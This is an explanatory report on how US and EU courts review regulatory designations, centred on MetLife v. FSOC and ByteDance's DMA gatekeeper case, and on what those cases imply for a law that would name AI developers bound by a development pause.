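# Court challenges to regulatory designation in finance and digital markets, and what they imply for naming AI developers bound by a pause

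## Why a pause would require naming companies, and how courts review such decisions

Designation is a regulator's formal decision that a named company falls under a special set of duties. A legislature first passes a law that creates the duties and describes in general terms the companies that should bear them. A regulator then examines particular companies and names those that fit the description. A company that disagrees can ask a court to cancel the decision. Legislatures use designation when the duties would be too heavy for a whole industry and a list of names in the statute would soon go out of date.

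In finance, for example, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) after the 2008 financial crisis. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC place companies that are not banks, such as insurers, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve if their financial distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". MetLife, a large US insurer, sued over its designation and won in 2016. In that case, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) listed the consequences of designation: capital requirements, limits on borrowing, liquidity rules, a plan for winding the company up, and anything further the Federal Reserve chooses to require. Under the EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, the European Commission designates large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must then follow rules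 of conduct that keep their markets open to rivals and fair to users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued over its gatekeeper designation, lost in 2024 and lost again on appeal in late 2026.

### The pause scenario

A pause on AI development, meaning a binding halt or limit on training or deploying models above a stated level of danger, would raise the same question of which companies are on the list. An industry-wide pause on named developers is still hypothetical. Suppose one developer runs a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous task, and finds that its newest model can do most of the work of designing a biological weapon. Suppose also that the law already treats that ability as crossing the danger threshold, and that the regulator accepts the developer's report. The regulator's finding that the threshold has been crossed would then cover only one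 model at one company.

Several developers have promised to stop in such circumstances. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from September 2026, quotes three of them: Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic, in 2023, committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Each promise covers only the company's own models. A developer that keeps such a promise alone loses ground to its competitors, and if a competitor is three months from the same ability, the public gains about three months. This is the case for a pause that binds competitors by law.

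The regulator would have to decide which rivals the pause binds. One may have already passed the danger level without disclosing it, another may be two months behind, and a company that trains very large models for weather forecasting may never come near it. A threshold based on computing power would include the forecaster. If the regulator instead waits until each rival's model fails the same evaluation, the pause will bind each company only after its model is already dangerous. The regulator could also try to predict which companies will soon reach that level, but the evidence for that concerns unfinished models, and the rivals hold most of it. These rules produce different lists, and any company near the cutoff has good reason to sue.

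### Where the law stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that lets a regulator impose such a pause on named developers. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that Congress had done little to rein in the industry, even as some industry leaders asked for guardrails. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but those duties do not include an industry-wide pause.

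The main bipartisan proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, sorts developers by size and places more duties on the larger ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties: model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. These duties would give a regulator much of the information it needs to name companies for a pause, but not the power to order one.

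A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October 2026, comes closer. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). In a designation, the regulator decides first and the company then sues, but here the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before a model could be blocked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Since each petition would concern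 a particular model, a pause across the industry would probably take one petition per model, each with its own evidence. Anthropic has said that it will revise parts of the draft.

State law is not an obvious substitute. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override them. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

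### Binding by definition and binding by name

Congress could try to write a pause without naming companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. It would apply to any "person or entity" whose system meets its definitions, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, though Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

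A law of this type binds everyone it describes from the day it takes effect. No regulator has to build a case about a particular company first, which is a large advantage when the danger is moving quickly. But each developer has to work out for itself whether the description fits, and the penalties for being wrong are severe. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

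A developer can find it hard to guess whether the bill covers its systems. The bill also bans any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article, compares that wording with a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The article doesn't settle whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but argues that "automate" already covers today's frontier systems, because the bill's sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar said that the bill would not pause all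 AI systems. The article's argument and Casar's statement can both be true, so some developers would still not know whether they had to stop.

Under a designation law, the regulator answers that question in advance. It examines the developer and issues a written decision that names it and gives reasons. The developer then knows whether it is bound and has a specific decision to contest. This process requires time and evidence from the regulator, which may also face a lawsuit for every company it names. The DMA combines the two methods. It sets numerical tests of size and reach that any company can apply to itself, and the Commission then issues a decision about the particular company.

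A pause that defined which developers it covered, instead of naming them, would probably still lead to naming companies later, because each enforcement action needs a defendant. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would require developers to submit plans to the new department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment. The bill would therefore produce decisions about individual companies in any case. A refusal is not strictly a designation, but it is a regulator's decision against one company, whose lawyers would look for the same weaknesses in it as in a designation.

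### How US courts review a designation

American courts review most decisions by federal agencies by asking whether they were "arbitrary and capricious". Section 113 of Dodd-Frank limits the court to that test when a company challenges an FSOC designation. The company can sue in the federal trial court for the district of its home office or in the one in Washington. The judge can only dismiss the case or order that the designation be rescinded.

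The test favours the agency. The judge checks whether the agency examined the relevant data, considered the relevant factors and gave a satisfactory explanation, and whether it made a clear error of judgment. If the decision has a rational basis, the judge must uphold it, even if he or she would have reached a different conclusion about whether the company is dangerous.

The review is also, in Collyer's phrase, "not toothless". An agency may change a published policy, but it must acknowledge the change. If companies have relied heavily on the old policy, the agency must justify the change more fully than it would an entirely new policy. It also may not ignore a factor that matters. MetLife won because of faults like these, and the judge did not have to find that the company was safe. A court reviewing an AI regulator's decision would likewise examine the regulator's records to see what it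 knew about each developer, which rules it had published beforehand, and whether its written reasons connect the two.

### How EU courts review a designation

In the EU, the equivalent lawsuit is an action for annulment, in which the company argues that a decision of an EU institution breaks EU law. If the company is right, the court annuls the decision and the institution must deal with any gap this leaves, according to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the ByteDance case. The court does not write a new designation itself. An error by the Commission leads to annulment only if it affects the decision's lawfulness.

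The General Court hears such a case first and decides both the facts and the law. The loser then has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, on points of law only. In a dispute about AI, a developer might argue that a capability evaluation did not measure what the Commission thought it did. That is largely a question of fact, so in practice only the General Court would consider it. The developer could also argue that the Commission demanded too much proof from it, and could take that argument to the Court of Justice because it is a question of law.

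### Who has to prove what

Lawyers distinguish between the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence has to be.

Suppose the rival that is two months behind has a model that completes the dangerous task in some test runs and fails in others, and experts disagree about what this means. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the rival stays off the list. But the law might contain a presumption, a conclusion that follows from set facts unless the company disproves it. For example, it might presume that a company belongs on the list if it trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the rival did so, it bears the burden of proof, and with the same test results it goes on the list.

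Standards of proof vary as widely. Under Dodd-Frank, regulators need only find that distress at the company "could" threaten financial stability, not that it would. A company that meets the DMA's numerical thresholds must offer arguments substantiated well enough "manifestly to call into question" the presumption against it. A prosecutor enforcing the criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

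Both questions come up twice, first before the regulator and then in court. A company may have no burden of proof during the regulator's inquiry but take one on when it sues, because the party challenging a decision ordinarily has to show what is wrong with it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would not face that change, because the Commerce Department would bring the case.

### What the insurer and platform cases can settle

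Neither ruling would bind a court hearing an AI case. The MetLife decision came from a single federal trial judge applying one section of Dodd-Frank, and other judges may disagree with it. The ByteDance judgments settle questions about the DMA. A court reviewing an AI designation would start with the AI statute and use the older cases only by analogy.

Some parts of these rulings would apply to a pause more readily than others. Collyer took the general test from Supreme Court decisions about car safety, broadcasting and power-plant emissions, which bind lower courts across most of federal regulation unless Congress writes a different test into the statute. FSOC's particular definitions do not apply that broadly. MetLife kept selling insurance and TikTok kept operating after designation, whereas a pause would stop the very work that led the regulator to name the developer. A court might well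 want stronger evidence before allowing that, though the regulator could point to the scale of the possible harm, an argument that FSOC and the Commission did not have.

Views differ on what a court should require of the regulator. One view, which draws on MetLife's victory, is that the regulator must prove the risk separately for each company it names. Another, supported by the ByteDance judgments, is that the regulator may presume that any developer meeting set numerical thresholds belongs on the list, unless the developer shows otherwise. A third is that courts should defer to the regulator's prediction, because the danger has not yet occurred and judges are poorly placed to estimate it.

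## The view that the regulator must prove the risk company by company

Designation puts duties on one company that its competitors do not bear, so supporters of company-by-company proof argue that the regulator should have to show that the company itself poses a risk. Evidence that an industry is dangerous does not show that a particular company in it is. If the regulator names a company on that evidence alone, the company has little to dispute, because the regulator has made no specific claim about it. Supporters therefore say the regulator should have to set out how trouble at the company would begin, how it would spread and roughly how much damage it would do. The company can then contest each step, and a judge can check whether the evidence supports it.

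The best legal support for this view is MetLife's victory over FSOC on 30 March 2016. FSOC had studied the insurer for 17 months, voted 9 to 1 to designate it and explained the decision in about 300 pages, but Judge Collyer rescinded the designation. She found that FSOC had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to failing or whether its failure would seriously damage the economy, although it had announced in 2012 that it would consider both.

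### What section 113 asks about a company

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act applies only to companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of their assets related to them. FSOC can designate such a company by a two-thirds vote that includes its chairperson, the Treasury Secretary, if the company meets either of two "determination standards".

Under the first standard, FSOC must find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. FSOC takes material financial distress to mean imminent danger of insolvency or default. Under the second standard, FSOC must find that the company's nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of activities could pose the same threat, whether or not the company is in distress. FSOC designated MetLife under the first standard only.

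Under either standard, FSOC must consider ten factors. Four describe the company's finances:

- its leverage, meaning how heavily it relies on borrowed money
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, including how much it depends on short-term funding

Four describe its place in the financial system:

- its dealings with other major financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit and of liquidity (ready cash)
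- its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority and underserved communities
- how far it manages assets for other people instead of owning them

The other two are the general character and size of the company's business, and how closely other regulators already supervise it. FSOC may add any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate.

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should carry, or how bad the damage had to be to count as a threat to financial stability. FSOC filled those gaps in its April 2012 Guidance, which it adopted after taking public comments.

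### The change of position that FSOC denied

The Guidance sorted the ten statutory factors into six categories. Three measured the damage that a company's distress would do to everyone else: size, interconnectedness, and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over its services). The other three measured how vulnerable the company was to distress: leverage, existing regulatory scrutiny, and "liquidity risk and maturity mismatch", which is the danger of paying for long-term assets with money that creditors can soon demand back.

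A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. A huge insurer with modest debts and customers who rarely withdraw their money might do great harm if it failed, yet be very unlikely to fail. Under the Guidance, such an insurer could expect FSOC to consider both questions. MetLife relied on the Guidance this way for years, including in several submissions to FSOC.

In the final decision, however, FSOC used all six categories only "to assess the potential effects of a company's material financial distress". It assumed the distress and asked what would follow. MetLife argued that this contradicted the Guidance, and FSOC gave three answers.

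FSOC's main answer was that the same features make a company vulnerable and make its distress spread. This makes some sense, because a company that relies on short-term loans is more likely to run out of cash and, when it does, will have to sell more assets quickly. But in the Guidance, FSOC had used leverage, liquidity and regulatory scrutiny to judge the company before it was in trouble, and Collyer held FSOC to that.

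FSOC also argued that assessing a company's "vulnerability" to distress is different from estimating how likely distress is, and that it had never promised to estimate likelihood. The judge replied that the Guidance described highly leveraged and lightly regulated companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable", which she read as a commitment to evaluate likelihood. This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning, since a sentence about which companies are more vulnerable does not obviously promise an estimate of probability. But the result did not depend on it, because FSOC had not assessed vulnerability separately either.

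At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer told the judge, "Our position has been consistent all the way along," but also argued, as a fallback, that if FSOC had changed its position, it had explained why. The final decision had said that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. The judge pointed out that this remark came from a passage about what the statute required, and that FSOC had not connected it to any change in the Guidance.

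That denial was fatal because an agency must acknowledge a change of policy, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated a single, passing swear word on television, and then announced that it would no longer do so. Broadcasters sued, and the Court held that the new policy was not arbitrary. An agency must also have good reasons for a new policy, and the statute must permit it. But the agency does not have to convince a judge that the new policy is better than the old one. It only has to believe so itself, and a deliberate change is normally sufficient evidence of that belief.

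The FCC won because it had openly acknowledged the change. FSOC could not use the same defence while insisting that nothing had changed. Collyer noted that she could not weigh FSOC's reasons for a new policy because FSOC had never compared it with the old one. MetLife would probably have lost this part of its case if FSOC had written in 2014 that it used to assess vulnerability but would now look only at the consequences of failure, because the 2008 crisis had shown how badly regulators predict which firms will fail.

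### The losses that FSOC did not estimate

The other departure from the Guidance concerned the size of the harm. FSOC had said in 2012 that it would find a threat to financial stability only if the damage to financial markets would be "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It had also described channels through which the damage might spread, and it relied on two of them for MetLife. In the exposure channel, the company's creditors lose money. In the asset liquidation channel, the company sells its investments quickly to raise cash, which lowers their prices and causes losses for other firms that hold similar investments.

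For the exposure channel, FSOC mostly added up what MetLife owed. One item was $30.6 billion of funding-agreement-backed securities, which are bonds whose repayment depends on a contract with the insurer. FSOC wrote that the holders, including investment funds and large banks, "could sustain losses" if MetLife were in distress, but it did not say how large those losses might be. The holders would lose the full $30.6 billion only if they recovered nothing. If they recovered a hypothetical 80 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $6 billion. Collyer listed more than a dozen other passages in which FSOC wrote that someone "could sustain losses" or "could suffer losses", also without a number.

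MetLife had asked FSOC to reduce its exposure totals by an expected recovery rate. FSOC refused, because the totals helped it judge how interconnected MetLife was and compare it with other institutions. It stressed that its figures "are not estimates of market participants' expected losses". The judge saw this as the main problem, because FSOC had not said what would happen if MetLife failed.

MetLife had also asked FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures to account for collateral, meaning assets that a creditor can keep if it is not repaid. FSOC refused this too, because creditors who seize collateral tend to sell it, and a wave of such sales would push down prices and hurt other firms holding the same assets. Collateral therefore reduces the danger in the exposure channel only by increasing it in the asset liquidation channel.

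That reply is economically plausible, but it does not justify how FSOC counted the risk. If collateral moves the danger from the exposure channel to the asset liquidation channel, FSOC should have lowered its estimate for the first and raised its estimate for the second. Instead, it counted the danger in both channels without measuring it in either.

FSOC also had to connect losses at particular firms to damage across the economy. It wrote that even fairly modest losses could lead institutions to adjust their balance sheets in ways that destabilise markets. It did not project the losses, identify the institutions that would react or explain how this would affect markets. Courts normally defer heavily to agencies' predictions, but Collyer held that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction", so FSOC had given her no prediction to defer to.

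The distinction affects what a company can contest. MetLife could not refute the $30.6 billion figure, because it correctly stated what MetLife owed, and it would be the same whether MetLife's failure would do great harm or little. To predict the harm, the regulator would have had to estimate what share of the money the bondholders would recover, which kinds of institution would bear the losses, and how far those institutions would then cut their lending. MetLife could have challenged any of those estimates with its own evidence.

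The judge observed that FSOC's method would have suited the second determination standard, under which a company's interconnectedness can itself be the source of the threat. But FSOC had relied on the first standard, and a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. FSOC therefore had to show how MetLife's distress would cause the damage.

Either departure from the Guidance was enough for the court to rescind the designation. FSOC also lost on a separate ground, because it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

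### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling supports company-by-company proof less firmly than its outcome suggests. Collyer held that FSOC had said it would assess the likelihood of failure and estimate losses, and then had not. She did not hold that section 113 itself requires FSOC to do either. In a footnote, she declined to accept all of MetLife's theories about the missing loss estimates and relied on the narrower point that FSOC had erred "by contradicting its own Guidance", so her order granted that claim only in part. In another footnote, she accepted that FSOC has the authority to interpret the statute and objected only that it had abandoned a formal interpretation without explanation.

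A regulator might therefore have to prove less if it has committed to less in its own guidance. FSOC drew this conclusion when it rewrote its rules in 2023. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2023), FSOC reasoned that the MetLife opinion does not bind other district courts, and that the judge's statements about likelihood rested partly on guidance FSOC had since changed.

Even without any guidance, an agency must still connect the facts it found to its conclusion. FSOC's inference from "could sustain losses" to serious harm across the economy would look weak under that test too. The judge wrote that she could not uphold a finding of severe damage when FSOC had refused to do the analysis, "even on arbitrary-and-capricious review". A later court could read that sentence as a freestanding requirement or as a comment on the Guidance. The more cautious reading is that a regulator must make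 the prediction its decision depends on, but need not attach a probability to it unless a statute or its own rules require one.

MetLife also argued that FSOC could not designate it at all, because more than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were outside the United States and did not count as "financial" under the statute. Without them, MetLife would have fallen below the 85% line. Collyer rejected this argument because MetLife's foreign insurance businesses were at the very least "related to" its financial activities, which is all the statute's asset-based test requires. FSOC had also pointed out that in 2000, when MetLife sought financial holding company status, it certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. The ruling therefore left FSOC able to designate large insurers, and in principle FSOC could have designated MetLife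 again with a better explanation.

The judge did not rule on MetLife's remaining arguments. FSOC appealed, but after a change of administration the two sides settled in January 2018, which ended the appeal before a ruling. No appeals court has decided whether Dodd-Frank requires what FSOC promised in the Guidance.

### FSOC's rules since 2012

Since the ruling, FSOC has replaced its guidance twice and proposed to replace it a third time. The versions differ most on three points.

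| Version | Likelihood of the company's distress | Activities before companies? | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 Guidance | Three of six categories assess vulnerability to distress | No | Damage to markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage" on the economy |
| 2019 guidance | FSOC must assess it | Yes | Damage to markets sufficient to inflict "severe damage" on the economy |
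| 2023 guidance and framework | FSOC does not assess it | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | FSOC must assess it, but need not find distress reasonably likely | Yes | Damage to markets sufficient to inflict "severe damage" on the economy |

The 2019 guidance introduced an "activities-based approach". Under this approach, FSOC first looks for products or practices that are risky whichever company engages in them, and asks existing regulators to deal with them. For example, if many insurers relied on the same fragile kind of short-term funding, FSOC would first ask insurance regulators to restrict it for all of them. It would consider naming an individual company only if this did not work or could not work. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) described designation's new role as a "last resort".

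FSOC said it put activities first because rules for a whole market do not distort competition in the way that singling out one firm can, and because existing regulators usually know more about the companies and products involved. Heath Tarbert sat on FSOC as head of the agency that regulates futures markets. In *Statement of CFTC Chairman Heath P. Tarbert on the New Activities-Based Approach*, Tarbert (2019) said he voted for the guidance partly because FSOC would work closely with existing regulators.

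The 2019 guidance also committed FSOC to assess how likely a company was to fall into distress and to designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. A company in MetLife's position would have gained most of what MetLife had asked for in court without suing.

Critics thought FSOC's 2019 process had made its designation power almost unusable. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) mentions an estimate by two former heads of FSOC and two former heads of the Federal Reserve that a designation under that process would take six years or more. Some critics also argued that the 2019 definition had changed the statute's "could" to "would", because FSOC had to show that the economy would suffer severe damage.

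In 2023 FSOC largely agreed with the critics and removed the new steps. It kept the activities-based approach as an option, but no longer as something to try before designation. It said it stopped assessing how likely a company was to fail because Congress had not asked for this and because the assessment could itself cause a failure. If word got out that FSOC thought a company might fail, the company's creditors could rush to withdraw their money.

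FSOC also addressed the point on which it had lost in 2016. A separate document, the 2023 Analytic Framework, lists "vulnerabilities" such as leverage and reliance on short-term funding. FSOC stated that these "are not meant to relate to the likelihood of a company's material financial distress". It had taken a similar position against MetLife, but this time it published the position in advance, identified it as a change from the 2019 guidance and gave reasons. A company designated under the 2023 rules could not easily repeat MetLife's argument about vulnerability. It would have to persuade a court that the statute itself requires an assessment of likelihood.

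Under the 2023 rules, FSOC still promised to analyze each company using data about the company, its market and its existing regulation, rather than apply a general formula. It declined to bring back the uniform numerical thresholds it had used in 2012 to pick companies for review, partly because they might become obsolete as the industry changed.

FSOC's March 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would restore most of the 2019 approach. FSOC would again turn to individual companies only if a risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed" through an activities-based approach. It would also again assess how likely a company is to fall into distress, using measures such as distance to default, which estimates how far a company is from being unable to pay its debts. The assessment would assume a weak economy and stress across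 the financial industry, so a company could not rely on its strength in good times.

This promise is limited. FSOC would study what could cause a company distress and use the results to judge how much good a designation would do. Because financial failures are hard to predict, it would "not seek to determine" that distress is reasonably likely. A company with a low chance of failing could still be designated if its failure would be disastrous enough.

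Lawyers and advocates disagree about whether FSOC should take on these duties again. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described assessing likelihood and weighing costs as consistent with the MetLife opinion. AFR Education Fund (2026), an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, opposed the proposal and quoted the statutory words "could pose a threat". FSOC concedes part of the critics' case in its economic analysis, which lists as the proposal's main expected drawback that the extra steps may delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively. It also argues that assessing likelihood helps it avoid burdening companies that are very unlikely to fail.

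The proposal was still pending in the autumn. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of FSOC's 15 July meeting says that FSOC would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the 29 September meeting, mentions votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 rules stay in force until FSOC adopts new ones.

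No company has challenged the later versions of the guidance in court, because FSOC has not used them to designate anyone. It designated four companies under section 113, all in 2013 and 2014. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the last of them lost its designation early in the first Trump administration. The changes of 2019 and 2023 still show that guidance alone gives companies little protection. FSOC proposed the 2023 version in April and adopted it in November, so it took seven months to remove the assurance that it would consider how likely a company was to fail. A legislature that wants a lasting requirement for company-by-company proof would have to write it into the statute.

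### What published criteria would commit an AI regulator to

No regulator has yet published criteria for naming AI developers in a pause, so the lessons for AI are inferences from the financial case. Suppose Congress gives a regulator this power and the regulator, like FSOC in 2012, explains in advance how it will use it, listing six criteria. Three concern the harm a developer's model could do: its results in capability evaluations, how many people can use it, and how much it can do without human supervision. The other three concern how likely that harm is at that developer: how well the company protects the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) from theft, how well its safeguards block dangerous requests, and its record of past incidents.

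The regulator then names a developer with excellent security. In its decision, it discusses the evaluation results at length but mentions security only as something that affects how far the harm would spread. FSOC made nearly the same mistake. The developer's lawyers could point out that the regulator had promised in its criteria to judge security as a protection against harm and had not done so. They would not have to show that the model was safe.

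The regulator could avoid the problem by doing the assessment it had promised, or by stating in the decision that it no longer gives much weight to security and explaining why. If thieves had recently stolen a model from another well-defended company, for example, that would probably be a good enough reason under *Fox*, even if some experts disagreed. The regulator could not safely drop the heading and deny that anything had changed.

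The criteria would also have to define the danger, and the regulator would have to apply that definition. Suppose the criteria define a dangerous model as one that would enable someone with an ordinary biology degree to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If the regulator listed the developer's computing power, staff and number of users, and concluded that its model "could contribute to" such an attack, the decision would resemble FSOC's list of exposures. The figures would be accurate, but they would not show how the model helps anyone make a weapon.

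Safeguards would raise the same question as MetLife's collateral. If the regulator tested a model with its safeguards switched off, the developer would ask what the result would have been with them on. The regulator might answer that safeguards are useless once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can remove them. That answer is serious, as was FSOC's point about the sale of collateral, but it makes theft the main danger, so the regulator would have to assess the risk of theft at this particular developer.

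It would be wiser to follow the 2023 model and let the regulator either regulate activities or name companies first, depending on the danger. A rule for every training run of a certain kind would treat competitors alike, and no developer could complain that the regulator had singled it out. But if the criteria required such a rule first, any developer named without it would have a strong argument in court. The process could also be too slow. FSOC's was estimated to take six years, and even one year would be too long if a rival developer were three months from a dangerous ability.

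The same caution applies to predictions about a developer. A regulator that promised to name only companies "likely" to reach the danger level within six months would have to defend that forecast in every case. The wording of FSOC's 2026 proposal suggests a more modest commitment. The regulator would examine what would bring a developer to that level, without promising to find that the developer will probably reach it. FSOC's worry about causing a run has no exact equivalent in AI, but publishing a detailed finding that a company is close to a dangerous ability could still do damage, because it would show thieves whose weights are worth stealing.

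Publishing no criteria would protect the regulator less than it might expect. The regulator could not depart from criteria it had never published, but the court would still require a reasoned decision, and each developer's lawyers would compare that decision with the regulator's earlier decisions about other companies. After a few cases, those decisions would work much like published criteria, though nobody would have planned them as a whole. Developers would also lose the chance to correct a problem before the regulator named them.

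The regulator would soon have to revise any list of capability evaluations it published, because evaluations go out of date as models improve. FSOC has been slow to revise its own designation guidance. In 2019 it bound itself by rule to give public notice and take comments before changing the guidance, although it considers the guidance non-binding and believes the law does not otherwise require this. The 2023 revision took more than six months from proposal to adoption, and the one proposed in March 2026 was unfinished six months later. An AI regulator that made the same commitment for its list of evaluations might still be reading comments when a competitor's model passed the danger level.

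FSOC's pledge covers its designation guidance but not separate documents, such as the 2023 Analytic Framework, and an AI regulator could copy that limit. It could keep its definition of the danger and its main considerations in a document that it changes only after public comment, and put the tests and passing scores in a technical annex that it can update within weeks. The annex would still be subject to *Fox*. FSOC accepts the same for its own proposed guidance, which "is not a binding rule", but any departure from its process would require a reasoned explanation that acknowledges the change. For a new test of biological skills, the explanation could be a single page stating what the old test was, why it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, and which decisions will rely on the new one.

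## The view that meeting set numbers should create a presumption

Proving a risk company by company can take a regulator years, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. Supporters of a presumption would have the legislature choose numbers that usually go with the risk, such as a very large number of users. Each company would still get its own decision, but one that reached those numbers would have to show that it is an exception.

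Under the DMA, meeting set numbers creates a presumption that a company is a gatekeeper. On 17 July 2024, in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*, five judges of the General Court upheld the European Commission's decision to designate ByteDance as a gatekeeper. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA’s Little Piece of Heaven* describes the ruling as the first to address the law's legal standards directly. ByteDance appealed, and in October 2026 an Advocate General advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal, but no judgment had appeared by early December.

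### Three requirements and the numbers attached to them

The DMA covers "core platform services", which include social networks, video-sharing platforms, search engines and web browsers. Under Article 3(1), the Commission can designate a company that provides one of them only if the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach users, and its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably about to become so.

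None of these requirements is numerical, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a company meets them. Article 3(2) therefore sets a numerical test for each. If a company passes a test, the Commission presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption | ByteDance's position |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states | Turnover below the threshold, market value far above it, TikTok available in every member state |
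| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 125 million end users in 2022 and more than 10,000 business users |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years | Met in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

A company that reaches the numbers must notify the Commission. With the notification, it may argue that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which its service operates. A gatekeeper must meet all three requirements, so the company only has to rebut one of the presumptions. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" any of them, the Commission may reject the arguments and designate the company straight away. If they do, the next step is a market investigation, a fuller inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

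ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission designated it on 5 September, about nine weeks later, without opening a market investigation. By comparison, FSOC studied MetLife for 17 months before designating it.

### Why legislators did not rely on competition law

The EU could already act against powerful platforms under Article 102 of its founding treaty, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. In the DMA's recitals (the numbered statements of purpose at the start of an EU law), the legislators explained why they thought this was not enough. Article 102 does not cover companies that control access to customers but are not dominant in the legal sense. The Commission can enforce it only after the conduct has occurred, and each case requires a long investigation of complicated facts. Some member states had also begun to write their own rules, so a platform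 could face different duties in different countries.

Delay matters more in these markets than in most, because adding a user costs a platform almost nothing and each new user makes a social network more useful to the others. A platform that gets ahead can therefore become very hard to catch while the Commission is still collecting documents. Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty* reports that the law came out of frustration with antitrust cases that dragged on for years while Google, Meta and Apple kept growing, and that officials in Brussels feared regulators were acting too late to prevent the damage.

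Supporters can also point out that the Commission uses designation to decide which companies must follow a set of rules from now on. Because it is not accusing those companies of breaking a rule, it has no past misconduct to prove.

### What ByteDance conceded

ByteDance first told the Commission that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, not a social network, and that it had not met the user thresholds for three years. In court, ByteDance accepted that TikTok was a social network and that all the numbers in the table were met, so all three presumptions applied. The only question left was whether its rebuttal was good enough.

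The concession about social networks hurt ByteDance's case. ByteDance later argued that people hardly use TikTok "as a social network", because they mostly watch videos, and that it lacks Facebook's network of personal connections. It also wanted the judges to compare TikTok's size with that of YouTube, DailyMotion and Vimeo. The judges answered each of these arguments at least partly by referring to the classification that ByteDance had left unchallenged. A company that thinks the regulator has put it in the wrong category needs to challenge that classification directly.

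### How strong a rebuttal has to be

The General Court held that ByteDance's arguments had to be capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in question. ByteDance had argued that raising doubts, or offering prima facie evidence (evidence that supports a claim unless rebutted), should be enough. This argument has some appeal, since the purpose of an investigation is to resolve doubts, but the court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a higher standard.

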